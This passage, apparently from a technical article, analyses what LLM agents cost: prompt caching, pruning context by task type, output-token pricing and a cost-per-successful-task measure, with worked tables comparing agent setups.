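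The ratio of two on the programming task is more believable, but caching might reverse it. The agent that keeps its full history adds only to the end of it. If it sent that history in separate blocks that the cache could match, its 1.25 million input tokens would cost about as much as 200,000 at full price. The other agent drops its oldest messages as it goes. This changes the start of the conversation, so much of its 600,000 input tokens would stay at full price. *TokenPilot* found the same weakness when fixed placeholders saved less for agents that keep only a window of recent messages.

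### Removing old work by type

In *Beyond Compaction*, Semenov and Dorofeev (2026) let the agent label each stretch of its work as exploration, such as searching files, or action, such as editing them. The agent also records which exploration each action relied on. When the context exceeds 80,000 tokens, code removes finished actions first, because their effects are already in the files. It removes exploration only after removing every action that relied on it, and it never removes the user's messages.

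With this method, GPT-5.4 worked through all 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 in one session. Each run used over 80 million tokens and cost about $55, or about 91 cents per solved task. The agent solved 68.25% of the tasks, compared with 68.40% when each task had a fresh session, which shows that a long session need not lower accuracy. But the tasks are independent, so the agent needed nothing from earlier ones, and the result is little evidence of whether the method keeps the right information.

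A small test with linked tasks in three software projects is more relevant there. The method cost 23% less than ordinary summaries. On the Linux kernel, the agent using the method still had the details of its first change when the second task needed them, while the agent with a summary had to search for them again. However, each version ran only once per project, and the agent using the method needed human help when it got stuck on the last kernel task.

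Capping the context made sessions 20% to 70% cheaper. Semenov and Dorofeev attribute this partly to a stable opening that the cache can reuse, but shorter inputs are a likelier reason. Their method removes text near the start, which they explain prevents the cache from reusing what follows. With a cap of about 50,000 tokens, sessions cost as little as a third of what they did with caps above 120,000, and accuracy held up. But tasks took up to twice as long because the agent explored the same code again.

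### What token totals leave out

Total token counts weight input and output equally, although Anthropic and OpenAI charge five times as much for output at standard rates. This matters for records because the model writes them as output. In the 100-step example, writing a 100-token patch at every step adds the equivalent of 50,000 full-price input tokens. Rewriting the full 800-token record at every step adds 400,000, which makes the record version more expensive than the cached transcript on all the models in the table above. Patches are therefore much cheaper than full rewrites, and records written by code are cheaper still.

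Checks and retries add to this, and they helped make STAGE more expensive than a single agent in most comparisons.

Using fewer tokens doesn't always make an agent faster, either. On Jabbarvaziri's settings task, the agent with the summary took 373 seconds, while the one that reread everything took 116. A customer in the shop may notice that delay but not a difference of a few cents.

Finally, somebody has to write and maintain the schema and the graph, and none of these experiments measures what that work costs. The cost hardly matters when it is spread over a million orders, but for a workflow that runs fifty times it could easily exceed the total token cost.

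### Cost per successful task

A cheap run that fails still costs money, so the most useful measure is total spending divided by the number of successes. For N tasks with a setup cost A, a cost c per attempt, a success rate s and a cost h for dealing with each failure, it is

(A + N·c + N·(1 − s)·h) / (N·s)

If only the model bill counts, this reduces to c/s. The robot with subagents then costs $1.14 per success and the single agent $2.99.

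Dividing cost by the number of successes can change which system looks cheapest. Lee and colleagues also tested CaP-X, an agent that controls a robot by writing programs, and removed the ready-made grasping tool from both systems.

| Without the grasping tool | CaP-X | RobotUse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens per attempt | 146,000 | 420,000 |
| Cost per attempt | $0.20 | $0.41 |
| Successes in 40 attempts | 7 | 15 |
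| Cost per success | $1.16 | $1.09 |
| Time per success | 92 minutes | 60 minutes |

CaP-X used about a third of the tokens but cost slightly more per success. One more success would have lowered that cost to $1.01, so the data don't establish which is cheaper, but they do show that token count is a poor guide to cost per success.

Without h, the measure can favor a system that is cheap because it is unreliable. In the handoff experiments, GPT-5.6 Luna alone cost about 10 cents per solved task and Sol alone cost 56 cents, but Luna left 41% of the tasks unsolved, and somebody would still have to do them.

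In the shop, a failure might mean a few minutes of staff time to redirect a parcel. With invented but plausible figures, that cost can easily outweigh the model bill:

| Per order | Record | Transcript |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens | 30,000 | 150,000 |
| Model cost | $0.05 | $0.09 |
| Success rate | 90% | 95% |
| Cost per success, model only | $0.06 | $0.09 |
| Cost per success, with $2 per failure | $0.28 | $0.20 |

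The record uses 120,000 fewer tokens than the transcript, a fifth as many, but the transcript costs less per success once the cost of failures is included, because its success rate is five percentage points higher. A $1,000 schema spread over 10,000 orders would add 11 cents per success to the record's cost. If the success rates were swapped, the record would cost 16 cents per success and the transcript 32, before the schema.
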